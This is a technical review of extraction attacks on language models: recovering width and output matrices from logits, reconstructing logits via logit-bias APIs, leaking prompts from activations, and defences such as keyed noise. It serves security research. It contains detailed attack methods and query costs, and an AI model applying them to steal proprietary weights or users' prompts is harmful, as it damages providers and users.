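# Recovering the weights and hidden states of language models: extraction attacks and how they are tested

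## The parts of a language model and what an attacker can observe

Model extraction is the recovery of a machine-learning model's parameters, internal states or behaviour from what an outsider can observe. The outsider may be a customer who sends text to a language model and reads the replies, a cloud operator whose hardware runs part of the computation, or anyone who downloads a published file of weights. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) defines model extraction as the replication of proprietary models through limited queries, and separates it from attacks that use a model to learn about its training data. When a language model is deployed, the text that users send is also secret. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private inference on a provider's servers, is meant to hide the provider's weights from the user and the user's prompt from the provider.

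### From a token to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a tokenizer splits text into. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current models do this with a decoder-only transformer, a network in which the computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. Meta's Llama family is a convenient example because other open models, such as Qwen and Mistral, adopted much of its design. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for the Llama design.

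The model first looks up the token in an embedding table, which holds one vector of h numbers for each vocabulary token. This vector is the token's first hidden state, x, and h is the model's width. A stack of layers then transforms x and leaves its length at h throughout. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block F computes a correction that the model adds to the existing state:

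x ← x + F(RMSNorm(x)), where RMSNorm(x) = √h · x / ‖x‖

The addition is called the residual connection. RMSNorm, the normalisation step, rescales the vector so that the root mean square of its coordinates is 1. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which can be folded into the next weight matrix. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the family, gives training stability as the reason for normalising each block's input instead of its output.

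In the attention block, the model projects each normalised hidden state into a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys at its own and all earlier positions, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and another matrix projects their joined results back to width h. Servers usually keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, called the KV cache. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so it is the reason a single hidden state can carry traces of a whole prompt.

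The feed-forward block treats each position separately. In its older form it computes W₂·φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is a non-linear activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, or GELU, a smooth relative of it. Each row of W₁, with the matching column of W₂, forms one hidden unit. Llama uses a gated block instead:

W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

Here SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. This variant is called SwiGLU. LLaMA uses it with two thirds of 4h hidden units, or roughly 10,900 when the width h is 4,096.

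After the last layer the model normalises once more and obtains the final hidden state. The output matrix W, with one row per vocabulary token, turns this state into one raw score per token, the logits. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which gives probabilities. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, compress the whole computation for a prompt p into one line:

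f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

The function g is the part of the model that computes the final hidden state. The LLaMA models have widths of 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At the smallest width, the output matrix W has about 131 million entries, under 2 percent of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. The logit vector has 32,000 entries but is computed from only 4,096 numbers, and attacks that recover the width exploit this redundancy.

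Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. An attacker who sees only probabilities, or their logarithms (logprobs), can therefore at best learn the logits up to an unknown constant added to all of them.

### Seven levels of access

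Researchers describe an attack by its oracle, the interface that determines what the attacker can send and what comes back. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks five oracles for image classifiers: the top label alone, the label with its score, the top k scores, all scores, and all logits. Work on language models needs a longer list because attackers may also have access to the model's internal computation.

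| Access level | What reaches the attacker | The usual secret |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The tokens that the model emits | The weights |
| A few logprobs | Logprobs of the top few tokens, sometimes with control over a logit bias | The weights |
| All logits | The full vector W · g(p) for each prompt | The weights |
| Disguised activations | Hidden states after a secret reordering or mixing | The user's prompt |
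| Plain hidden states | Hidden states as the model computes them, or a part of them | The user's prompt |
| Free queries to one block | The exact output of one block for any input vector | The weights of that block |
| Altered copies of the weights | A weight file after an unknown transformation | The original weights, or the transformation |

Most commercial services sit at the top of this table. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of copying models that grade text, notes that most language-model APIs return free-form text without full probability vectors. Some services have offered more information. When Carlini and colleagues did their work, OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens and let users add a logit bias between −100 and 100 to as many as 300 tokens. Developers used the bias for ordinary purposes such as constraining a model's output.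 After the researchers disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or raise its cost.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned all logits. They use such a service as a teaching example, but it matters in practice because attacks on interfaces that return less information first reconstruct the logits and then proceed as if the service had returned them. An attacker can recover logits even from an interface that returns no logprobs, provided it accepts a logit bias, but this takes more queries.

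An attacker can gain access to activations on the server. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) proposes a system in which a trusted execution environment (a hardware-isolated enclave) holds the hidden states of a batch as a matrix H with one row per token. The enclave draws a fresh secret matrix A, sends U = AH to an ordinary graphics processor, receives UM for some public weight matrix M, and multiplies by A⁻¹ to obtain HM. An attacker who controls the graphics processor sees M and the disguised activations U and UM, but not A or H.

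Without such a disguise, even a small sample of a model's internal state can reveal private information. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tests this on the recurrent state of a Granite model, a running memory that some architectures carry from token to token. An observer who saw 8,192 coordinates, 0.149 percent of that state, could name a private condition mentioned in the conversation in 68.8 percent of cases in one run and 82.8 percent in another, compared with 25 percent for guessing. These figures do not carry over directly to the hidden state of a Llama layer, which differs from recurrent state, though both are internal vectors computed from the user's text.

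Letting an attacker query a block freely is a much stronger assumption. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) let the attacker choose any input vector for one feed-forward block and read the raw output vector. The attacker also knows the block's dimensions, activation function and place in the network. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that such access may arise where operators split a model into modules and run them separately. An attacker who sees the state after the residual addition can subtract the known input to get the block's output.

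A customer of an ordinary API cannot choose a feed-forward block's inputs or read its outputs directly. Shi and Fu (2026) assume this access when they attack gated blocks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, and they say that deriving a block's responses from the model's final outputs remains unsolved. Supplying the required inputs is also an obstacle. Their method for SwiGLU probes the block with vectors whose coordinates have standard deviations of about 0.04, 4 and 30. In a running Llama model, RMSNorm fixes the length of the vector entering the block, apart from the effect of a learned scale, so text prompts would be unlikely to produce inputs across that range.

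An attacker who has an altered copy of the weights may not need to query the model. Belikov and Fedotov describe the Secure Transformer Inference Protocol (STIP), in which a user picks a secret permutation π, the model's owner reorders the weights to match, and an untrusted machine runs the reordered model on reordered prompts. If the original matrix M is public, the machine's operator can compare it with the altered copy M′ = πᵀM, solve for π, and reverse the permutation of the user's data. KV-Shield, which permutes attention weights to protect the KV cache, has the same weakness. In other cases, the altered weights are published and the original weights are withheld.

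The order of the levels is therefore rough. It follows how directly the attacker accesses the model's internals, but the levels assume different starting knowledge. For example, an operator who reads the plain hidden states of a public model already has every weight. The list also omits physical side channels. Carlini and colleagues assume an oracle that leaks nothing beyond its answer, while other researchers have extracted networks by measuring a processor's power use.

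### Copying behaviour and recovering weights

Attackers with the same oracle can have different goals. In functional extraction, the attacker builds a model that gives the same outputs as the target, whether or not the weights match. In weight recovery, the attacker computes the target's own parameters, except for differences that no query could detect.

Jagielski and colleagues separate two goals for copying a model's behaviour. Task accuracy is the probability that the copy's top label is correct. Fidelity, in the form they measure, is the probability that the copy's top label matches the target's, for inputs from a chosen distribution. The two goals conflict wherever the target is wrong. If an image classifier labels a husky as a wolf, an accurate copy should output "husky" and a faithful copy should output "wolf". A thief who wants a free product cares about accuracy, while an attacker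 who wants to test further attacks offline needs fidelity, because a deceptive input that works on a faithful copy is more likely to work on the original.

Functional equivalence, the strictest form of fidelity, requires the copy to agree with the original on every possible input. Carlini and colleagues call this condition "fidelity", while Jagielski and colleagues use that word for a weaker one. No attack can guarantee equivalence for all networks with a reasonable number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks with 3k hidden units that output zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs, and prove that extracting them takes on the order of pᵏ queries when each input coordinate can take p values. With 8-bit inputs and twelve hidden units, that is about 4 billion queries. They also prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets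 of weights are known. These are worst cases built for the proof, and the same paper describes an efficient attack on trained two-layer networks that assumes they have no behavior confined to such a tiny fraction of inputs.

An attacker can copy a model's behaviour without recovering its weights, or recover some weights without being able to copy its behaviour. Hasan and Vassilev point out that two networks can agree on a set of queries and still have very different weights, so they score the recovered weight directions separately from the copy's behaviour. An attacker who recovers only the output matrix has part of the target model but cannot generate a sentence with it. Shi and Fu add a stricter test, storage recovery, which requires every recovered number to equal the stored one after rounding. In four experiments on blocks running in finite-precision arithmetic, their copies had median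 output errors below 5 percent, but none reproduced every stored weight.

### Why weights come back only up to symmetries

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the limit:

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(3x − 1) + 5 · ReLU(4 − x)

Now swap the two units, multiply the weights inside the first by 10, and divide its outer weight by 10:

f(x) = 5 · ReLU(4 − x) + 0.2 · ReLU(30x − 10)

At x = 1 both formulas give 19. They agree at every other x too, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, and the order of terms doesn't affect a sum. An attacker therefore can't distinguish the two sets of weights by querying the network. A change of this kind is called a symmetry. Because of symmetries, an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can at best find the family of equivalent networks that includes the target, which is why Jagielski and colleagues dismiss exact extraction as impossible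 for ReLU networks.

Symmetries vary by architecture, though hidden units can always be reordered without changing the output. Unlike ReLU, SiLU does not scale its output in proportion to its input, so in a gated block the size of each row of W_gate affects the output and an attacker may be able to recover it. The other branch is linear, so multiplying a row of W_up by any non-zero c and dividing the matching column of W_down by c does not change the output. Some ambiguities come from the attack method rather than the network. Hasan and Vassilev recover each weight direction only up to its sign, because the curvature they measure is the same for a direction and its opposite. Shi and Fu resolve the corresponding sign in gated blocks by comparing the outputs at x and −x.

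The output matrix W has a symmetry, because it can change without affecting the logits if the rest of the model changes to match. For any invertible h × h matrix S, W · g(p) = (W · S) · (S⁻¹ · g(p)), so W and W · S produce the same logits if some transformer has S⁻¹ · g(p) as its final hidden state. Carlini and colleagues prove that such a transformer exists by transforming what every layer writes into the hidden state and undoing the transformation wherever a layer reads from it. RMSNorm divides by the vector's length, so in models that use it this construction works only if S preserves lengths, as rotations and reflections do. At a width of 4,096, this leaves about 8.4 million of the 131 million numbers in W undetermined. If the provider stores weights in 4 or 8 bits, Carlini and colleagues expect only one matrix in this family to fall on the permitted values, which would determine the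 remaining numbers, but finding it is NP-hard in general. Recovered weights have to be aligned with the true weights across such symmetries before the two can be compared.

### Open models as stand-ins and as targets

Most of this research uses "open" models, a term that covers several kinds of disclosure. At a minimum, it means that anyone can download the weights. The developer may or may not also publish the training data. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) calls LLaMA open source and notes that Meta trained it only on publicly available datasets, but a developer can use public datasets without releasing the assembled corpus. A developer can also publish the architecture and keep the weights private, as DeepMind did with Gopher-7B, which Carlini and colleagues used in one of their tests.

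Researchers can test an extraction attack on an open model by running it as though the weights were unknown, then comparing the result with the published file. Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models before attacking five OpenAI models with permission and relying on OpenAI to confirm the widths they had found. The test is fair only if the attack uses nothing from the published file too early. Shi and Fu give their procedure the block's dimensions, activation function and number format, and use the stored weights only to score a finished recovery. They did not test the procedure with incorrect information about the block, which an attacker on a secret model could well have.

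An open model can also be the system under attack, in which case the secret is what its users send through it. For example, a company may run Llama on rented processors whose operator knows every weight. Public weights then help the attacker directly, as the failure of STIP shows. Belikov and Fedotov therefore assume an adversary who knows the architecture, the weights and every detail of the protocol except the new secrets generated for each batch.

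## Recovering the width and the output matrix from logits

An attacker who receives every logit for each prompt can compute a model's width, and then its output matrix up to an unknown linear transformation. Carlini and colleagues developed both attacks and tested them on six open models. The attacks use only the model's last step, so the kind of network that produced the final hidden state doesn't matter. They work because that state has far fewer coordinates than the logit vector.

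### Why the logits have low rank

Suppose an attacker sends n prompts and writes the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is the output matrix W times the final hidden state for that prompt, so

Q = W · H

where column i of H is the hidden state g(pᵢ). W has h columns and H has h rows. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of Q is at most h. If W and H both have rank h, then so does Q, and the attacker learns the width by computing its rank.

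Consider a toy model with four tokens and a width of two. The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table:

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The secret hidden states for the three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3). The third is the sum of the first two, so the third column of logits is also the sum of the first two columns. Any fourth prompt would also give a weighted sum of those two columns, because every pair of numbers is a weighted sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Each response has four entries, but together the responses span only two dimensions, so the width is two.

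The count is too low if the hidden states for all the prompts lie in a smaller subspace, or if the columns of W are linearly dependent. Carlini and colleagues consider both very unlikely in a trained model, though one of their six test models came close to the first case.

### Singular values, rounding and the number of queries

Even tiny rounding errors can make the columns of Q strictly linearly independent. The attacker therefore uses the singular value decomposition, which writes Q as U · Σ · Vᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of V, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values in decreasing order. Each singular value measures how far the responses extend in one direction.

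In the toy case, the singular values are 12.48, 2.86 and 0. If an error turns the 7 in the table into 7.01, the third singular value rises to about 0.003 and the other two barely change. The attacker divides each singular value by the next one and looks for the largest ratio. The first ratio is about 4 and the second is above 800, so the estimate, called the numerical rank, is still two.

The method tolerates small errors because adding an error matrix E to Q changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of E. This bound is called Weyl's inequality, and Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) use it to analyse the attack in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* The gap after position h stays visible as long as the h-th singular value is well above the bound. Rounding to the 16-bit format fp16 changes a number by at most about 0.05 percent over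 the format's normal range, which leaves a clear gap on Llama-type models.

Storing the weights themselves in fewer bits doesn't hide the width either. Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaMA-7B with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights and recovered the same width from the same number of queries. This is expected from the rank argument, because a coarsely rounded W still has h columns.

The attacker needs slightly more than h responses. With fewer, Q has fewer than h columns, so all its singular values are substantial and there is no drop to find. Each response beyond the first h adds only a singular value produced by rounding. For Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the number of substantial singular values stopped growing after 2,048 queries. An attacker who doesn't know h in advance can keep adding prompts until the count levels off.

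Any set of more than h tokens will normally give the same rank as the full vocabulary, so about 5,000 of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 logits per prompt would be enough. This matters on services where each logit costs money to reconstruct.

### Results on six open models

Carlini and colleagues compared the recovered width and output matrix with the true ones for each model. The last column shows the root mean square (RMS) error over all entries of W.

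| Model | True width | Recovered width | RMS error of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 · 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 · 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 · 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 · 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 · 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 · 10⁻⁵ |

Five of the six estimates are within one of the true width. An attacker could correct these small errors by guessing, since designers tend to choose round numbers. All six true widths are multiples of 64, and rounding each estimate to the nearest multiple of 64 gives the right answer, even for GPT-2 Small.

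The GPT-2 Small result of 757 is too far from the true width of 768 to be a counting error. Carlini and colleagues ran 10,000 queries and applied the singular value decomposition directly to the model's final hidden states. Only 757 directions were substantial, so the other eleven were lost before the output matrix was applied. When they repeated the computation in 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 directions appeared, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the rest. GPT-2 Small therefore uses its full width, but its hidden states extend so little in a few directions that rounding at lower precision hides them. It is unclear how low that precision has to be, because Carlini and colleagues label the model as 32-bit in their table of results and as 16-bit where they plot its hidden states.

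The attack therefore measures an effective width, the number of directions in which the hidden states extend by more than the rounding error. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) reproduced the effect in a small artificial model by confining its hidden states to a subspace, and the attack returned the subspace's dimension. Corrupted outputs can instead make the estimate too high. In an example from *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), a model of width 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600 if 504 of the collected outputs were corrupted.

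An attacker can also use the same singular values to tell which normalisation a model uses. LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, first subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, which confines the result to h − 1 dimensions. Most models with LayerNorm then add a learned constant vector, the bias, which restores full rank. If the attacker subtracts one response from all the others, the bias cancels and the rank falls to h − 1, whereas with RMSNorm it stays at h. Carlini and colleagues correctly identified the normalisation in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models this way, although at 16-bit precision they had to subtract the average response instead of a single one. Gopher-7B was a useful check because it combines RMSNorm with bias terms, and the test did not misclassify it as a LayerNorm model.

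### From the width to the output matrix

The decomposition that gives the width also gives the output matrix, multiplied by something unknown. Multiplying Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ by V on the right gives Q · V = U · Σ. Since Q is also W · H,

U · Σ = W · (H · V) = W · G

after dropping all but the h largest singular values. G = H · V is an h × h matrix that the attacker doesn't know, because it depends on the hidden states.

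In the toy case, the attacker can skip the decomposition and take the first two columns of logits as the recovered matrix. Its rows are (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5), which are the rows of W multiplied by a matrix G with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). In a real attack, the decomposition uses all n responses, which improves numerical precision.

The multiplication preserves linear relations between the rows of W. In the true matrix, row C is the sum of rows A and B, and row D is twice row A minus row B. The recovered rows obey the same two equations. But lengths and angles are not preserved. The true rows A and B are perpendicular and equally long, while the recovered ones are neither. An attacker therefore could not rely on distances between the recovered rows to learn which tokens the model represents similarly.

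To score the recovery, Carlini and colleagues used least squares to find the h × h matrix that best maps the recovered matrix onto the true W, and then measured the remaining error. The errors range from 3 · 10⁻⁵ to 6 · 10⁻⁴. A randomly initialised matrix differs from the true weights by about 2 · 10⁻², roughly 33 to 670 times as much.

The recovery itself, rather than the fitting step, must account for the small errors. For LLaMA-7B, the fitting step adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while W has 131 million entries. A random matrix of that shape would capture about 13 percent of the squared size of W after fitting, which lowers the RMS error by only about 7 percent.

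### What stays undetermined

At a width of 4,096, the unknown G contains 16.8 million numbers. In theory, an attacker can remove part of this ambiguity. The final normalisation puts all hidden states on a sphere centred on the origin, and a linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid. If the attacker can work out the exact shape of that ellipsoid, the only remaining ambiguity is a rotation or reflection (an orthogonal matrix), which, unlike a general G, preserves lengths and angles.

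Carlini and colleagues give a procedure for this. The attacker expresses each logit vector z in the h coordinates x = Uᵀz. For an ellipsoid centred on the origin, every response satisfies

xᵀ · A · x = 1

for one unknown symmetric matrix A. The equation is quadratic in x, but x is known, and the equation is linear in the entries of A. With enough responses the attacker can solve for A, factor it as A = Mᵀ · M, and obtain W = U · M⁻¹ · O for some orthogonal matrix O. A bias in the normalisation step shifts the ellipsoid, which adds its centre to the unknowns. The recovered W includes the learned scale of the normalisation step.

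For the toy model, A has three distinct entries, so three responses would determine a centred ellipse. However, the number of unknowns grows with the square of the width, and the time to solve for them grows with up to the sixth power of the width. A model of width 4,096 would require about 8.4 million complete logit vectors, whereas the ordinary attack needs slightly over 4,096. The system of equations would have some 70 trillion coefficients. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the procedure only on Pythia-14M, a very small model. For larger models, the attack in practice recovers the output matrix only up to a general G.

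The ellipsoid step is also more sensitive to noise than the rank. Khilar tested both on an artificial model of width 64 with logits of typical size 1. Without noise, the recovered matrix matched the true one to about 6 · 10⁻¹⁶ after being rotated to align with it. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the error was 3 · 10⁻⁴, and it grew in proportion to the noise. The width estimated from the rank was 64 at every noise level tested, including a standard deviation of 1.

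Further responses cannot remove the remaining rotation, because a transformer with rotated internal states gives identical logits. Knowing how the provider stores the weights might help remove it. Suppose we know that the toy W contains only whole numbers. Rotating it by 30 degrees turns the row (1, 0) into a row containing 0.87, which the storage format does not allow. Only special changes, such as swapping the two columns or flipping a column's sign, keep every entry whole. Weights stored in 4 or 8 bits are also limited to certain values, though on a finer grid, so quantisation could in principle identify the true matrix. Finding it is hard in general, though particular cases may be easier, and Carlini and colleagues leave this to future work.

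### The same result from probabilities

Finlayson and colleagues found the rank argument independently and at the same time. They start from probabilities, which services are more likely to return than logits. The attacker takes the logarithm of each probability and subtracts the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary. The result equals the logits minus their average. In the toy case, the logits 1, 2, 3 and 0 become −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and −1.5. Subtracting an average is a linear operation, so the centred vectors still span at most h dimensions.

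Finlayson and colleagues tested Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, collecting about 1,000 more outputs than the width. The singular values dropped exactly at the true width.

Carlini and colleagues emphasise the stolen matrix, while Finlayson and colleagues are more interested in the subspace that its columns span, which they call the model's image. W and W · G have the same image, so G need not be known. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M and tested whether it lay in the images of several checkpoints and similar models. It lay only in its own checkpoint's image, and not in those of the checkpoints saved immediately before and after. A customer could use this test to check which model a service is running, or to notice that the provider has changed it.

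They also suggest recovering W up to a rotation by assuming that all its rows have the same length, but they did not test this. This assumption has less support than the one behind the ellipsoid method, because the architecture enforces equal lengths for normalised hidden states, but nothing enforces them for the rows of W.

### When the hidden states are known

The unknown G arises because the attacker sees Q but not H. If the attacker knew H, they could solve Q = W · H directly for W. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) had already described an attack on models where the attacker can compute H. These models were text classifiers that used BERT, a public language model, to turn a text into a vector, and one private layer to turn the vector into a score for each class. The attacker can get the private layer's input by running BERT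 on the same text they send to the classifier.

The private layer computes A · y + b for a known vector y. Each query gives one linear equation per class, so if y has length h, then h + 1 suitable queries determine A and b. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used more queries and solved the equations by least squares for numerical stability. If the service returns logprobs, the attacker subtracts the first class's value from the others. Solving with these differences recovers A and b except for a shift common to all classes, which does not affect the probabilities.

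They tested the attack on a two-class task, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and a three-class task, judging how one sentence relates to another. When the developer had trained only the private layer and left BERT unchanged, the copy agreed with the target on every test input. The sentiment task took as many queries as the vector has coordinates, which is 768 for BERT-base, and the three-class task took twice as many, or 1,536. The queries could be ordinary task text, so the provider would have trouble telling them apart from normal use.

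The attack weakens when the developer also adjusts BERT during training, because the attacker then computes the wrong y. On the sentiment task, agreement was about 10 percent below that of a copy trained on the target's answers, though the attack used 1,821 queries instead of 67,349. On the sentence-pair task, the attack did poorly. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues then trained a copy first, used its adjusted version of BERT to estimate y, and solved for the last layer again. With enough queries, this nearly always achieved higher agreement than training alone, by up to 4 percent.

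### What the width reveals about size

The width and the vocabulary size together determine the exact size of the output matrix. The width also gives a good estimate of the size of each layer. In the Llama design, the attention block has four h × h matrices, where h is the width, and the three matrices of the feed-forward block have about 8h² parameters in total. A layer therefore has about 12h² parameters, or 201 million at a width of 4,096. LLaMA-7B has 32 such layers, for 6.4 billion parameters, and the embedding table and output matrix bring the total to 6.7 billion.

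The logits give no direct evidence of the number of layers, so an attacker can only guess the total parameter count from the designs of other models. Finlayson and colleagues guessed the size of an OpenAI model this way, observing that most known transformers of width 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters and that unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse. But depth varies even among the test models above. GPT-2 XL is narrower than Pythia-1.4B but has slightly more parameters, because it has 48 layers to Pythia's 24.

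Inferring a model's total size from its width is even less reliable for mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many feed-forward blocks but use only a few for each token, so one model can be several times larger than another with the same width and depth. At best, the width of such a model is a guide to how many parameters it uses for each token.

### Hiding the rank

The attack depends on a linear output layer that is narrower than the vocabulary, which researchers call the softmax bottleneck. This is still the normal design, and *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes the standard softmax layer as the most popular choice for modern transformers. Models that read and write single bytes are an exception because their vocabulary of a few hundred symbols is smaller than their width, so the logits can fill the whole output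 space.

A provider who keeps the standard design can try to disguise the rank. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the output matrix of GPT-2 Small, perpendicular to the real ones and small enough not to affect predictions, and fed random numbers into them. The singular values then suggested a width of 1,024. This misleads an attacker about the width, but the subspace the attacker recovers still contains the real columns.

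Boyle and colleagues instead change the logits, but their experiments on Mistral-7B show that this can easily fail. Adding the same secret vector to every response raises the rank by at most one. Adding fresh random noise to every response is a stronger defence, but an attacker can repeat each prompt and average the answers, and in their tests the defence degraded at around 40 repetitions. They also tried sorting the noise into the same order as the logits, so that adding it would not change the ranking of tokens. But the sorted noise alone, without the logits, had a drop in its singular values at the model's true width, so the order of the logits is evidently enough to reveal the width.

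Boyle and colleagues' preferred defence uses a secret key to derive the noise from the final hidden state. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging repeated answers doesn't remove it, and different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Before adding the noise, they pass each logit through the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), which preserves the order of the tokens and makes the noise less likely to change it. They report that the version with Gaussian noise kept output quality high and withstood every attack they considered, including averaging and robust principal component analysis, which can separate a low-rank matrix from large errors in a small share of its entries. The evidence is experimental, so it doesn't rule out an attack designed later.

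### Beyond the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, because the layers below the output matrix are nonlinear. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), also without using the weights, finds low-rank structure in logits over whole sequences of tokens. This result describes the model's behaviour but does not recover a deeper layer.

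Khilar used an artificial model of width 64, with 32 hidden units in its feed-forward block, to study what can be learned about that block from the final hidden states above it. The inputs to the block varied in only 8 dimensions. The ordinary attack returned a width of 40, the sum of the 8 input dimensions and the 32 directions that the block could add. Within small neighbourhoods of the recovered states, the measured dimension was only 7 or 8, because the states lay on a curved surface that was locally flat. The difference between the two figures suggests a non-linear block, which could not be detected from the singular values alone.

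That block's weights could not be fully recovered. Of the 2,048 numbers in its first weight matrix, 1,792 could change without affecting any output, because they acted only on directions that the inputs never used. Khilar takes this as the reason the attack stops at one layer. But that proportion, 87.5 percent, follows from the choice to use only 8 of the 64 input dimensions, and the hidden states of a real transformer may use nearly all of their dimensions. In that case, much less of the matrix would be unrecoverable in principle, and the obstacle would be that there is no known method for inverting the non-linear layers from the final outputs.

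## Rebuilding full logits from a restricted API

To find a model's width from its logits, an attacker needs the logits of several thousand tokens for each prompt, but commercial services have returned the logprobs of only a few. Finlayson and colleagues think this is probably because full outputs are large and expensive to send, since OpenAI's vocabularies contain over 100,000 tokens. Providers may also want to withhold full outputs because others can use them to train an imitation of the model or work out a hidden prompt.

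Attackers could get around this restriction with the logit bias. Adding a large enough number to a token's logit moves that token into the list of most likely tokens, and the service then reports its logprob. An attacker can repeat one prompt, biasing a few different tokens each time, until they have logprobs for the whole vocabulary. If the service returned logits, the attacker would only have to subtract the bias. Logprobs make this harder because softmax divides by a sum over all tokens, and the bias changes that sum.

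### The reference token

Carlini and colleagues solve this by comparing every token with the most likely one, R. Suppose the attacker wants the logit of some other token i and adds a bias β to it. Write z for the original logits, y for the logprobs that the API returns, and S for the sum of the exponentiated logits after the bias. Then

y_i = z_i + β − log S

y_R = z_R − log S

Both equations contain the same S, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

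z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + β

Carlini and colleagues print β with a minus sign, but their own definition of y gives a plus sign, as does the equivalent formula from Finlayson and colleagues.

In the toy model of the previous section, the first prompt gave tokens A, B, C and D the logits 1, 2, 3 and 0. Suppose the API returns only the top two logprobs. Without a bias, it returns −0.44 for C and −1.44 for B, and does not return D. With a bias of 10 on D, it returns −0.00137 for D and −7.00137 for C. The formula gives −7.00137 + 0.00137 + 10 = 3, which is the true gap between the logits of C and D. The attacker can set the logit of C to zero and measure the others relative to it, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax output.

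When an API returns five logprobs, each query compares four tokens with R, so each logit takes 0.25 queries. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. For a model of width 4,096, the attacker needs slightly over 4,096 prompts. Finding the width requires logits for only slightly over 4,096 tokens per prompt, or about 4.2 million queries in total. Recovering the whole output matrix requires logits for the full vocabulary, which takes about 102 million queries.

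Providers charge by the token, so Carlini and colleagues also count tokens. A one-token prompt with a one-token reply uses two tokens for four logits, or 0.5 tokens per logit. GPT-3.5 Turbo added seven tokens of overhead to each query, which raised the figure to 2.25. They reduced it by collecting logits for several contexts in one query. A strong bias on one token x makes the model emit x repeatedly, while a weaker bias on four other tokens keeps them in the top five but below x. Each x lengthens the text, so the API returns logprobs for a new context every time. With ten emitted tokens, the attack uses 0.025 queries and 0.45 tokens per logit, including the overhead.

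### Why five logits per query worked worse than four

The reference token takes up one of the five places in each reply. Both research groups derived a formula that uses all five. If the API returns the biased probabilities q₁ to q₅, and Q is their sum, then Finlayson and colleagues' version gives the original probability of token i as

p_i = q_i / (e^β · (1 − Q) + Q)

This method should take 0.20 queries per logit, but it took 0.64 in Carlini and colleagues' tests. Its precision, measured as the average number of bits on which the recovered and true logits agree, was only 11.5 bits, compared with 23.0 bits for the reference-token method.

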